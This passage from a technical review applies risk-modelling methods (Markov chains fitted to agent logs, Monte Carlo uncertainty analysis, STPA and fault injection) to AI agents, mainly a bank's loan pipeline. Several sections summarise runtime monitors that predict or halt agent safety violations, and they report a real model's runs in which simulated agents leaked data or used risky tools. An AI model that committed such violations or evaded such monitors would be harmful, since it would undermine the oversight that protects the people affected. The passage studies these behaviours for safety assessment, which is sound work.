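They report that the penalty becomes the largest term in a cancer-care scenario with a 12-hour horizon and a weight of 0.85. Twelve hours is 43,200 seconds, so an unscaled penalty in seconds could be at most 36,720, less than 4% of the banking agent's score. For the penalty to be the largest term, the clinical scenario must have a much smaller main score than the banking agent's or use another scaling factor. The penalty's size therefore doesn't by itself show that poor observability is more dangerous than clinical harm.

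### What the composition theorem proves

Karim and colleagues prove a composition theorem that connects the path description to the formula. If a path is valid and all its inputs exist, FRIESA-K assigns it a well-defined score. There is no ambiguity about which calculation to perform, so two analysts who use the same path, inputs and settings should get the same result.

The theorem does not show that the score is accurate. A bank could enter a severity of 900,000 or 9 million for the same path, and both scores would be well defined. The theorem also requires K to exist. If the modeled controls completely prevent catastrophe within the horizon, K is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

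Multiplying the inputs can also count the same harm twice. Suppose a wrongful approval costs a bank 20,000 directly and 5,000 in legal fees. If the analyst enters 25,000 as severity and then applies an amplification of 1.25 for the legal fees, the formula gives 31,250. Karim and colleagues also define F in two ways, as the frequency of integrity failures in one place and as attack frequency in another. If 1,000 forged payslips a year produce only 50 corrupted records, the choice of definition changes F by a factor of 20.

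The model treats the inputs in the numerator as independent, and the paper warns that correlations among those inputs, or overlap among controls, can bias the result. For example, large loans may attract more forgery and also cost more when they fail, in which case multiplying average frequency by average severity would understate the loss.

The theorem covers one path at a time and does not yet extend to several agents with overlapping controls. The four-stage loan pipeline has this problem because a single policy check might stop both a wrongful approval and a letter quoting the wrong income. A bank could score each path separately, but it would have no proven rule for combining the scores or for dividing the benefit of the check between the paths.

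Karim and colleagues describe the two cases as a demonstration of how to apply the formula, "not a universally calibrated estimator". Experts assigned the input values, and replacing them with measurements is future work. The score of 2,563,283 should therefore be treated as a rough estimate. If the severity of the robot's accident were between 1.5 million and 2.1 million instead of exactly 1.8 million, the score would be between about 2.1 million and 3.0 million.

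### STPA traces causes without a score

Many safety engineers look for dangerous behaviour without trying to calculate its probability. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard-analysis method that treats an accident as a failure to control a system, even if no part has broken. *RL-STPA* (2026) divides the method into five steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, work out why those actions might occur, and write requirements to prevent them.

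In the loan pipeline, an unsafe control action might be releasing a loan based on a record that the policy check has not approved. One possible cause is that the check reads a corrected record while the approving agent still holds the old copy. The analyst could require the agent to confirm that both stages used the same version. This analysis produces a specific repair but does not estimate how many wrongful approvals the repair would prevent.

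STPA's developers avoid such estimates on principle. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that the probability of a chain of failures can be calculated only if the failures follow a statistical pattern, and that software and human failures do not. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

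They also describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the lander's legs produced false signals as the legs opened, and the software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors' behaviour was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. Multiplying component failure rates would have missed this danger because no component had failed in the ordinary sense.

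*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) defines risk by how well controls enforce safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. K also measures the strength of controls, but expresses it as a ratio of probabilities.

The objection to probabilities is weaker for some language-model errors. A bank can estimate how often an extraction agent misreads payslips by testing it on thousands of representative ones, even if nobody can predict each error. Errors that arise from interactions are harder to count. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents often add a tool's output to the model's context, where it can influence all later reasoning. One misleading result could then affect a credit decision, a customer letter and a request to another tool, so a single ordered path would show only part of the harm.

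Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to advanced AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement that safeguards and oversight always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. An organisation can check whether it meets that requirement before it knows the probability of an accident. But if it can fund only one of two safeguards, it may not be able to choose between them using the requirement alone.

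Karim and colleagues criticise STPA for leaving out that comparison. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparative studies, STPA found every accident scenario that traditional methods found, and many more. They promote the method, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive, but finding additional scenarios is an advantage over a formula that scores only the paths an analyst supplies. A bank could use both methods. It might use STPA to discover that two agents are reading different copies of a record, measure how often the copies differ, and then use a Markov model to compare a version check with a faster review.

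## What does simulation over uncertain inputs add to a single estimate?

The scores for the warehouse robot and the banking agent are point estimates, so they do not show how much the results would change if an input were wrong. Repeating the calculation with many plausible inputs shows the range of results and sometimes changes the best single estimate.

Nuclear engineers have long separated parameter uncertainty from chance. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call the randomness of events "aleatory" and uncertainty from limited knowledge "epistemic" in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, their report on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) for the US nuclear regulator. In the loan model, the time a reviewer takes to reach a particular error is aleatory, and uncertainty about the reviewers' true average speed is epistemic.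 More data can improve the estimate of a distribution, but the variability itself remains (*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, 2026).

Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge, matters most in new systems. *Characterizing Epistemic Uncertainty for Launch Vehicle Designs*, which describes NASA's risk assessments, gives it the highest importance when a vehicle combines equipment that has flown with equipment that has not. An agent pipeline that went live last month also has a short operating record.

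### One loop inside another

Two-level Monte Carlo simulation handles the two uncertainties in separate loops. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, used it to estimate the pressure at which a cracked weld in a reactor's piping would burst after 60 years. For the loan agent, the procedure would be:

1. Draw an escalation rate and a containment rate from distributions that represent what the bank knows about them.
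2. Hold those rates fixed, simulate many trajectories and record the fraction that fail within four hours.
3. Return to step 1 and draw new rates.

After 1,000 passes, the analyst has 1,000 failure probabilities. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) treats the failure probability in this situation as a random variable.

With 5,000 trajectories per pass, this takes five million trajectories. The loan model can skip the inner simulation because its exact formula can replace step 2, and a ten-state chain needs only one matrix exponential per pass. When the inner simulation is unavoidable, each pass needs enough trajectories to keep random scatter small. With 100 trajectories per pass and a true failure probability of 0.196, chance alone would give the results a standard deviation of 0.04, and the analyst could mistake that scatter for uncertainty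 about the rates.

Drouin and colleagues advise adding draws to the outer loop until the standard error of the mean stops changing significantly or reaches a small preset value. They also recommend Latin hypercube sampling, which needs far fewer draws than ordinary sampling because it divides each input's range into equally likely slices and draws from every slice.

The distributions in step 1 are harder to get right than the number of draws. Where Unwin and colleagues found little or no published information about a parameter's uncertainty, they generally let it vary by 10% either side of its nominal value, which they considered adequate for a demonstration. A bank that did the same with its containment rate would get failure probabilities between 0.183 and 0.212, however little it knew about its reviewers.

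### Why the average differs from the point estimate

With escalation at 0.2 per hour and containment at 0.8, the probability of failure within four hours is 0.196. Suppose the bank knows only that its containment rate is either 0.2 or 1.4 per hour, with equal probability. The average rate is still 0.8, but the failure probability is 0.399 at the slow rate and 0.125 at the fast one. The average of these two probabilities is 0.262, a third higher than the single estimate.

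The cause is the shape of the curve that relates failure probability to containment rate. It falls steeply when containment is slow and flattens as containment gets faster, because few failures are left to prevent. Lowering the rate by 0.6 per hour adds 0.203 to the failure probability, while raising it by the same amount removes only 0.072. By Jensen's inequality, the average output of a curve that bends upwards like this one is higher than its output at the average input.

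Uncertainty can also lower the average failure probability. This happens with the escalation rate, because the failure probability rises more slowly as that rate increases. If containment is known to be 0.8 and escalation is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, the average failure probability is 0.179, lower than the 0.196 at the average escalation rate. An analyst can't correct a point estimate by routinely adding a margin, since the direction of the error depends on which input is uncertain.

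### The mean, the 95th percentile and the worst 5%

A thousand failure probabilities need summarising. The mean is the bank's best single figure for the chance that the next error causes a failure, given everything it knows and doesn't know. The 95th percentile is the value that only 5% of the draws exceed. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of those worst 5%. The table gives all three for the loan model, with escalation known to be 0.2 per hour:

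| Containment rate per hour | Mean | 95th percentile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.8 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| Anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4, all equally likely | 0.217 | 0.366 | 0.382 |
| Either 0.2 or 1.4, equally likely | 0.262 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 0.8, with a 2% chance that containment doesn't work at all | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.338 |

The last row shows why an analyst might want CVaR. A 2% chance of having no working containment lies beyond the 95th percentile, so that percentile doesn't change, but CVaR rises by more than two-thirds because it averages the whole tail. CVaR is also harder to estimate by simulation, because only one draw in 20 contributes to it and it depends on the part of the input distribution for which the bank has the least evidence.

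The choice of summary can change a decision. If the bank accepts a failure probability of up to 0.25, the second row passes on its mean of 0.217, even though there is a 30% chance that the true probability is above the limit. American nuclear regulators mostly compare means with their limits. Drouin and colleagues note that the mean in a typical reactor assessment lies around the 70th to 80th percentile, because a few very high values raise it. The mean therefore reflects some of the uncertainty, but they caution that no single figure captures the whole distribution.

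### Deciding which loop an input belongs in

The loan model also gave 0.262 when half of the errors were easy to contain and half were hard. The calculation is the same, but in that case the two rates applied to different errors, and here one unknown rate applies to all of them. With 50 misread incomes a year, the bank should expect about 13 wrongful approvals in either case. The chance of 20 or more in a year is about 2% if easy and hard errors arrive at random, but about 27% if all the errors share one unknown rate, because a bank with slow containment should expect 20 every year.

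A rate therefore belongs in the outer loop when one unknown value applies to all the runs the analyst is counting. For example, a language model's error rate on scanned payslips belongs there because every file passes through the same model. Differences between payslips belong in the inner loop.

Many cases are less clear. Unwin and colleagues reclassified inputs of the weld model by moving them between the loops, and compared several ways of reporting the results. From this limited analysis, they concluded that reclassifying inputs is likely, in general, to change the insights a decision-maker takes from such a study. Pooling every result into one distribution avoids the need to classify inputs, but it suits only a decision-maker who doesn't care where the uncertainty comes from. *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) observes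 that most computational techniques treat lack of knowledge as if it were randomness, and recommends keeping the two separate in regulatory work, where the form of a distribution can affect the outcome.

Keeping the loops separate can also show a difference that pooling hides. A bank may care less about an average year than about a bad one, and so want to know the number of wrongful approvals it would exceed in fewer than one year in 20. That number is 10 if containment is fast and 26 if it is slow. The gap of 16 comes entirely from not knowing the rate, so the bank can reduce it by collecting data.

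### The simulated scores of the robot and the banking agent

Karim and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each of their two cases:

| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| Simulated mean | 2,553,038 | 954,231 |
| Simulated 95th percentile | 6,766,279 | 2,348,066 |
| Mean compared with point estimate | −0.4% | −1.3% |
| 95th percentile ÷ point estimate | 2.64 | 2.43 |

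The paper does not make clear exactly what varied between simulations. It calls them Gillespie trajectories but describes the result as a distribution "over uncertain parameter values". A trajectory with fixed rates either ends in catastrophe or doesn't, so a single one can't give the control effectiveness K, which is a ratio of two probabilities. At least some inputs must have varied as well, and Karim and colleagues attribute the robot's wider range to uncertainty about severity and amplification. They do not state the input distributions, or whether they varied the transition rates and ran a separate batch of simulations for each set, so the simulation may be truly two-level or a single loop over the inputs.

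The close match between the means and the point estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The mean of a product of independent inputs equals the product of their means, however wide the distributions are. If the point estimates used mean values, the numerator of the score would therefore match on average regardless of the uncertainty in the inputs. Uncertainty about the rates could still shift the mean through K, but the observed gaps are small enough to be sampling noise, since the standard error of each mean is a little over 1% if the scores are roughly log-normal.

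The same assumption gives a CVaR of about 9.8 million for the robot and 3.3 million for the bank. Karim and colleagues mention CVaR as a way to summarise tails but report no value for either case.

They also report that uncertainty did not reverse the order of the two cases as they varied the strength of the controls. The summary curves do keep that order, but individual draws overlap considerably, and the bank's 95th percentile is close to the robot's mean. If the scores were independent and log-normal, the bank's would be higher in almost one in five pairs of draws. A company choosing which system to fix first would be less sure of the ranking than the two point estimates suggest.

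### Changing one input at a time

Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs affect the result most. The simplest version changes one input and keeps the rest fixed, as Karim and colleagues did when they weakened each control in turn. The resulting ranking holds only while every other control works at its normal strength.

With detection and response, adding the two separate losses overstated their joint effect. With other controls, the same sum can be far too low. Say the bank delays each payout, which holds escalation to 0.05 per hour instead of 0.35, and has a review team that contains errors at 1.4 per hour instead of 0.2. The failure probabilities within four hours are:

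| | Fast review (1.4) | Slow review (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Payout delay (0.05) | 0.034 | 0.126 |
| No payout delay (0.35) | 0.200 | 0.566 |

Removing the delay adds 0.165 to the top-left value, and slowing the review adds 0.092. Adding both increases to that value predicts 0.292 when both controls are weak, about half the true 0.566. Karim and colleagues suggest multiplying the separate benefits of controls as an approximation when their effects are nearly separable. Here that would predict 0.735, which is too high. One more calculation, with both controls weak, would give the true value directly.

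But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten controls with two settings each have 1,024 combinations. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the US electricity industry's research institute, advises on choosing logical combinations to test. A two-level simulation varies all the inputs at once, so the results include interactions without anyone having to pick them out.

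The analyst can then work out which uncertainty contributes most to the spread. If the four cells of the table are equally likely, learning the true escalation rate would remove 56% of the variance in the failure probability on average, and learning the containment rate would remove 32%. The remaining 12% comes from their interaction and disappears only when the bank knows both. If the two rates cost the same to measure, the bank should measure escalation first. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes the same two-level method for medical and food-safety risks and suggests using it this way to decide whether an uncertainty is worth reducing.

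### Inputs that rise and fall together

Treating the four cells as equally likely assumes that the two rates are unrelated, but a flood of urgent applications might both speed up payouts and slow down reviews. If fast escalation always coincides with slow containment, the mean failure probability rises from 0.232 to 0.300, and the chance of the worst cell rises from 25% to 50%. If fast escalation always coincides with fast containment, perhaps because reviewers prioritise urgent files, the mean falls to 0.163 and the worst cell never occurs.

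Inputs can also be correlated because the analyst estimated them from the same data. Drouin and colleagues give the example of two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both valves fail to open. The analyst has one estimate of the failure probability for this type of valve, with a mean of 0.0015 and a wide spread. If the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other. Drawing a separate value for each valve lets a high draw offset a low one, which in this example understates the mean probability of system failure by a factor of 2.7 and its variance by a factor of about 50. Drawing one value in each pass and using it for both valves corrects this.

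The same applies to two checks that run on the same language model. Suppose that, after testing, the bank thinks the model is equally likely to miss 2% or 18% of wrong incomes. Drawing a separate miss rate for each check gives an average chance of 1.0% that both miss an error. Using one draw for both gives 1.64%. That figure still assumes that, for any given miss rate, the checks fail independently. If both misread the same smudged digits, the risk is even higher. Drouin and colleagues stress that accounting for shared data does not account for shared causes of failure.

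Where the model adds risks instead of multiplying them, using the same data to estimate the rates of several stages widens the range of results without changing the mean much. The ten-stage pipeline with two errors in 100 test files had an estimated success rate between 48% and 98%, assuming all ten stages had the same unknown error rate. Drawing a separate rate for each stage would make the range about a third as wide, because high and low draws would largely cancel out, but this would be justified only if the bank had tested each stage separately.

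The upper tail of the FRIESA-K score is particularly sensitive to the assumption that its five inputs are independent, because the score multiplies them. For example, severity and amplification might both be log-normal, each with a 95th percentile twice its median. The 95th percentile of their product would then be about 2.7 times its median if they were independent, but four times if they rose and fell together. More severe accidents may well also spread further, in which case the published 95th percentiles for the robot and the bank are too low.

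## How can the model's probabilities be estimated from recorded agent runs?

Experts chose the inputs for Karim and colleagues' two cases. A bank that already runs a loan agent can also draw them from the agent's logs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a procedure that turns logs into a Markov chain, tests the chain against the logs and gives an interval for each probability. The chain moves once per logged step, so it uses probabilities instead of rates.

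### From log entries to states

A log entry might record that the loan agent called the document reader, received an error code and tried again. TraceToChain first converts each entry into a list of numbers, called features. Simple rules can produce these from the type of tool, the error code and whether the step was a retry, or a text encoder can produce them from the agent's written reasoning.

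TraceToChain then groups similar steps, and each group becomes a state, such as "plan", "tool call" or "retry". The grouping method, Ward clustering, starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. TraceToChain uses the number of groups with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer steps are to their own group than to the next nearest one. Success and failure are two more states, both absorbing.

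Groups like these can help predict how a real run will end. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) collected 50 runs per task from each of three language models, on benchmarks for customer service, function calling and clinical diagnosis. They kept only tasks with both successes and failures, encoded each action and tool response, and clustered the steps. Simple classifiers that used only the group labels scored between 0.68 and 0.95 on held-out runs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every success ranks above every failure. Adding the agents' written reasoning to the actions and responses did not improve the predictions, which is a reason to build features from tool calls instead. Gill and colleagues predicted outcomes but did not estimate transition probabilities.

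Steps that look similar can still differ in whether they use a wrong record, which is the difference that matters most for fault injection. When the loan agent passes on an income of 7,400 instead of 2,400, it calls the same tool and receives no error code. The correct and incorrect steps would probably fall into the same group, so the fitted chain would have no "record wrong and unnoticed" state for starting an injected run. The bank could add this state by auditing a sample of old files and labelling every step that used a wrong record.

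### Counting moves and smoothing the counts

Once every step has a state, estimating the chain's probabilities is mostly a matter of counting moves between states. If the log contains 200 moves out of "extract figures" and 150 of them lead to "policy check", the raw estimate for that move is 0.75. A run that someone stopped early contributes the moves it made but no ending. If the bank's staff tend to stop runs that look wrong, many failures will be missing from the counts.

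Raw counts give a probability of zero to anything absent from the log. TraceToChain avoids this with Laplace smoothing, which adds 1 to every count:

qᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ + 1)/(cᵢ + m + 2)

Here cᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, cᵢ is the total number of recorded moves out of state i, and m is the number of states other than success and failure. With five such states, the estimate of 0.75 becomes 151/207, or 0.73.

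Smoothing has a much larger effect on a failure that nobody has recorded. Suppose the log contains 98 moves out of "policy check", none of which leads to failure. The smoothed failure probability is 1/(98 + 7), or 1/105, entirely because of the added 1. A run that passed through the check ten times would have a 9% chance of failing there. If the true probability were one in 100,000, the estimate would be about 950 times too high, and the bank would need roughly 100,000 failure-free moves to bring it down that far. The raw estimate of zero is no better, since 98 moves can't rule out a failure probability of 1%.

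More detailed states make the problem worse. If the clustering split the policy check into two states with 49 moves each, both would get a failure probability of 1/57, nearly twice the original estimate, even though the log is the same.

### Intervals for the estimates

TraceToChain computes two kinds of interval. The first uses the smoothed counts for each state as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of probabilities that add up to 1. For the policy check with no recorded failures, the 95% interval for the failure probability runs from about 0.02% to 3.5%. An analyst can draw sets of probabilities from this distribution and use them in the outer loop of a two-level simulation.

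The second method is the bootstrap, which draws runs from the log at random, with replacement, and repeats the estimate on each new collection. In seven example chains, a typical 95% interval for the probability of a move between two states was about 11 percentage points wide with the first method and 8 to 10 with the second. But the bootstrap doesn't work for failures that are missing from the log, because redrawing the recorded runs can't produce them. The estimate of the policy check's failure probability would be near 1/105 in every new collection, so the interval would be far too narrow.

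Both intervals normally treat the states as fixed. Repeating the clustering for every bootstrap collection widens the intervals, according to *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, but they still don't account for uncertainty about the choice of features.

### Success and failure within a number of steps

The probability that a run succeeds within d steps has an exact formula:

R(d) = e(I − Q^d)(I − Q)⁻¹R₊

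The matrix Q contains the probabilities of moving between states other than success and failure, so it is not the generator matrix of a continuous-time chain. The row e has a 1 for the starting state and zeros elsewhere. The column R₊ gives the probability of moving to success from each state.

The inverse (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the average number of steps a run spends in each state before it ends, and the factor I − Q^d restricts this to the first d steps. The formula multiplies the expected number of steps in each state by the chance that a step from there leads to success, and sums the results. Replacing R₊ with the column of failure probabilities gives the chance of failure within d steps. To inject a fault, the analyst moves the 1 in e to the entry for a faulty state.

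With only one state, no matrices are necessary. Suppose each step ends in success with probability 0.10 and in failure with probability 0.02, so the run continues with probability 0.88. The chance of success within d steps is (0.10/0.12) × (1 − 0.88^d):

| Steps | Succeeded | Failed | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.394 | 0.079 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.601 | 0.120 | 0.279 |
| 20 | 0.769 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
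| No limit | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 |

After ten steps, 39.9% of runs have not succeeded, but only 12.0% have failed. A benchmark that counts unfinished runs as failures would give a failure rate more than three times the rate of harmful outcomes that a bank needs.

### Two tests of the fit

The formula is exact for the fitted chain, but the chain may describe the agent badly. TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes two checks.

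One check on completion times plots the share of successful runs in the log that had finished by each step and compares this curve with the one the chain predicts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, based on the largest gap between the curves, then indicates whether chance could explain the difference.

The other check tests whether the previous state still affects the next move once the present state is known. It fits a second-order chain, in which each move depends on the last two states, and compares it with the first-order chain using the Akaike information criterion, which favours a closer fit and penalises extra parameters. With five states, a first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and a second-order chain has up to 150. The criterion favours the second-order chain only if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than the number of added parameters, here up to 120.

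*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tested both checks on artificial data sets generated by known processes. Both checks accepted all 30 data sets from first-order chains. Another 15 data sets were built so that the previous state also influenced the next move. The completion-time check rejected none of these, while the second-order comparison rejected all 15. This kind of memory can change the order in which a run visits its states while leaving the distribution of completion times almost the same.

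The completion-time check can also miss a large error in the eventual failure probability, a limitation that matters more for estimating failure. Suppose we swapped the two probabilities in the one-state example, so that success had 0.02 per step and failure 0.10. The chance of ending at each step would still be 0.12, so successful runs would have the same distribution of completion times. Both versions would pass the check, although the eventual failure probability is 0.167 in the original and 0.833 in the swapped version.

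### The held-out test used synthetic runs

In a stricter test, the researchers generated 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks, including ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. They fitted a chain to 200 of each framework's runs and compared its predictions with the other 200. The largest gap between the predicted and observed chance of success at any horizon up to 50 steps was 0.053, and the median of the seven frameworks' largest gaps was 0.048.

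A 5.3-point gap is unsurprising even for a good fit. When about half of 200 runs succeed, the observed proportion has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and the fitted curve has sampling error too. But the gap is also larger than many of the failure probabilities a bank would want to estimate.

A program, not an agent, generated these runs from known Markov chains designed to resemble MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems. The framework names only indicate which summaries the chains imitate. The features were also easy to cluster because each state had its own marker with a little random noise added, and the distance between two markers was about 18 times the noise in any one feature. The test therefore shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when the runs come from one.

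*Measuring the Unmeasurable* states explicitly that this doesn't prove working agents follow Markov chains. It leaves raw runs from SWE-bench (a software-repair benchmark) and τ-bench (a customer-service benchmark) to future work because using them first requires stable definitions of step features.

### A chain fitted to a real model's runs

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) fitted a similar chain to 357 runs of the language model Claude Sonnet on 40 office and technical tasks. The tools and files were simulated, but the model chose its own actions. The chain's states were five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", based on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone.

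A statistical test rejected the assumption that these runs were first-order Markov, and using the previous state as well as the present one raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 75.3% to 81.6%. A monitor that warned of coming violations performed the same with or without the extra state, catching 94.7% of violations in the test runs and raising false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. An inaccurate chain can still be good enough to trigger a warning, but a risk score uses the probabilities themselves, so they need to be accurate.

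Pooling different tasks distorted those probabilities. In the combined chain, an agent at "mild" risk had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at "critical" risk. The order was backwards because mild states were especially common in the research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. With separate chains, the five-step probability from "mild" was 85.1% for those tasks, while it stayed below 5% from any state in system administration and debugging. The 100% violation rate for communication tasks is also questionable because the labels did not depend on what an email contained, so an email with all personal details removed may have counted as a leak.

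The chain also gives every run a 100% chance of an eventual violation, although only 186 of the 357 recorded runs (52%) contained one. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to their state definitions. Their model has no absorbing state for a finished task, so a simulated run continues until it reaches a violation. Removing the success exit from the one-state example would likewise raise its eventual failure probability from 0.167 to 1.

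When a chain fails its checks, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends splitting the log into more uniform parts, choosing different features or using a richer model. Splitting leaves less data for each chain. The debugging chain in *SAFETYDRIFT* had only two violations in 67 runs. Even if the runs were independent, that would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 10%. The runs came from ten tasks, so the real uncertainty is greater.

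### Repeated attempts that share a hidden condition

Benchmarks often run an agent several times on the same task. The measure pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, then pass^k is R^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − R)^k.

Attempts on the same loan file are not independent, because they share the same scan. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time on clean scans and 65% of the time on poor ones, and the bank receives equal numbers of each. The average success rate is 80%, but five attempts on one file give different results from five independent attempts:

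| Five attempts | If independent | On the same file |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 32.8% | 44.5% |
| All fail | 0.03% | 0.26% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that the difference always goes in this direction. If p is the success rate under the shared condition and E denotes an average over all conditions, then:

E[p^k] ≥ R^k and 1 − E[(1 − p)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^k

The proof applies Jensen's inequality to the curves p^k and (1 − p)^k, which both bend upwards. For two or more attempts, the two sides are equal only if the hidden condition has no effect on the success rate.

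The second inequality matters more for failure risk. A bank that relied on five attempts and assumed they were independent would underestimate by a factor of eight the chance that all five fail. The first inequality can help detect this mistake. With an average success rate of 80%, five independent attempts would all succeed 32.8% of the time, so an observed pass^5 of 44.5% suggests that some shared factor affects whether the attempts succeed.

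The inequalities assume that attempts are independent once the shared condition is fixed, so they do not cover cases where a failed attempt stays in the model's context and makes the next one more likely to fail. R must also be the success rate within the benchmark's step limit. The published formulas use the eventual success rate, which is 0.833 in the one-state example and gives a 58% chance of three successes in three attempts. If the benchmark stops each run after ten steps, the right rate is 0.601, and the chance falls to 22%.

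### Models that monitor an agent as it runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain fitted to logs to stop an agent before it causes harm. Experts define the chain's states with yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen. A monitor looks up the current state, computes the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

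ProbGuard also adds 1 to its counts, but only for moves that experts consider possible. In the loan pipeline, if reading a file can't release a loan, the move from reading to release keeps a probability of exactly zero. If a failure is possible but unrecorded, its probability comes entirely from the added 1.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues fitted each model to 30 runs and calculated how many a formal guarantee would need. For the household tasks, they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to be 95% confident that a computed probability was within 0.1 of the true value. That guarantee covers errors from limited data but not from badly chosen states, and a margin of 0.1 is too wide for most failure estimates. In simulated driving, some moves had probabilities below one in 100,000, and smoothing made the required number of runs impractically large. Using raw frequencies reduced that number to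 between 185 and 1,016 but gave a weaker guarantee.

The household monitor was useful even with 30 runs per task. Halting the agent whenever its probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 2.6%, but task completion also fell, from 59.4% to 10.4%. Warning the agent and letting it reconsider produced 14.1% unsafe outcomes and 47.7% completion. In the driving tests, the rate of false alarms on safe runs depended heavily on the threshold, rising from zero at 0.3 to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

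Defining states by hand takes expert time and has to be repeated when the agent changes. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu et al., 2026) replaces this work with a decision tree that splits logged situations by whichever condition best predicts the next tool call, such as whether the agent has written any files. *ATLAS* (2026) defines states by using a language model to group actions and observations.

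TriCEGAR also separates the agent's choice of tool from what the tool does, so it can compute the highest chance of success and the lowest chance of failure that any choice of tools could give. Both are best cases, but a bank assessing risk would want the worst case, which is the highest chance of failure. The software is a prototype, and Koohestani and colleagues have not yet built the step that corrects a poor set of states. In a test with 1,000 normal and 1,000 deliberately abnormal sequences of file operations, TriCEGAR detected unusual run lengths and unusual ratios of reading to writing, but the ratio check produced many false alarms.

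### Recorded counts and expert judgement

Logs are a clear improvement on expert estimates for events that happen often. After 200 moves out of "extract figures", the bank has a measured probability with an interval, and another analyst can reproduce it. Unrecorded failures are different. These are the estimates that four methods would give for a failure that never occurred in 98 moves:

| Method | Estimated failure probability |
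|---|---|
| Add 1 to every count, as in TraceToChain, with five states | 1 in 105 |
| Add 1 to possible moves only, as in ProbGuard, with four possible moves | 1 in 102 |
| Treat unrecorded moves as impossible, as in TriCEGAR | 0 |
| Combine the log with an expert estimate of 1 in 10,000 that counts as much as 100 recorded moves | 1 in 19,800 |

Every row uses the same log, so the differences come from the analyst's assumptions. Adding 1 to every count also assumes something about how likely failure is, without using any knowledge of loans. An expert's estimate may be just as wrong, but the bank can ask the expert to explain it.

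Logs also show how the agent behaved only with the controls it had at the time, but the control effectiveness K depends on what would happen without them. If reviewers have checked every file since the pipeline opened, the log contains no evidence of how often errors would cause harm without them. The bank could delete the reviewers' corrections from the fitted chain and recompute the result, but this assumes that the agent behaves the same way when nobody corrects it. To measure the difference, the bank would have to run the pipeline on test files without reviewers.

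## How are faults injected into running agents, and what do the tests find?

A bank's logs show how its loan agent handled the faults that happened to occur. To see how the agent responds to a particular fault, an experimenter has to inject it. Several research groups have injected faults into running agents, and their results range from almost no effect to the loss of most of the agent's performance. Much of this variation comes from how the tests were designed.

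### Where the injector sits

An injector is usually software that sits between two parts of a pipeline and changes what passes between them. It can delay or alter the reply from a tool, such as the document reader, or return an error instead. It can drop or edit a message between agents, such as the record that extraction sends to the policy check. It can change the language model's response before the rest of the agent acts on it. An experimenter can also damage the model itself by flipping bits in its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output.

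*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* injects faults by wrapping tool and API calls, and Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, also wraps tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, put a proxy on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface through which agents call tools. Zhou and colleagues intercepted messages between agents. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight and left them flipped for the whole run.

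| Study | Fault enters at | Models | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* | Tool and API calls | 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 191 tasks |
| Gupta | Tool calls | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 20 tasks, 1,280 runs |
| Iannillo and colleagues | MCP tool calls | gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B | 25 tasks, 1,350 runs, 450 of them in the fault condition |
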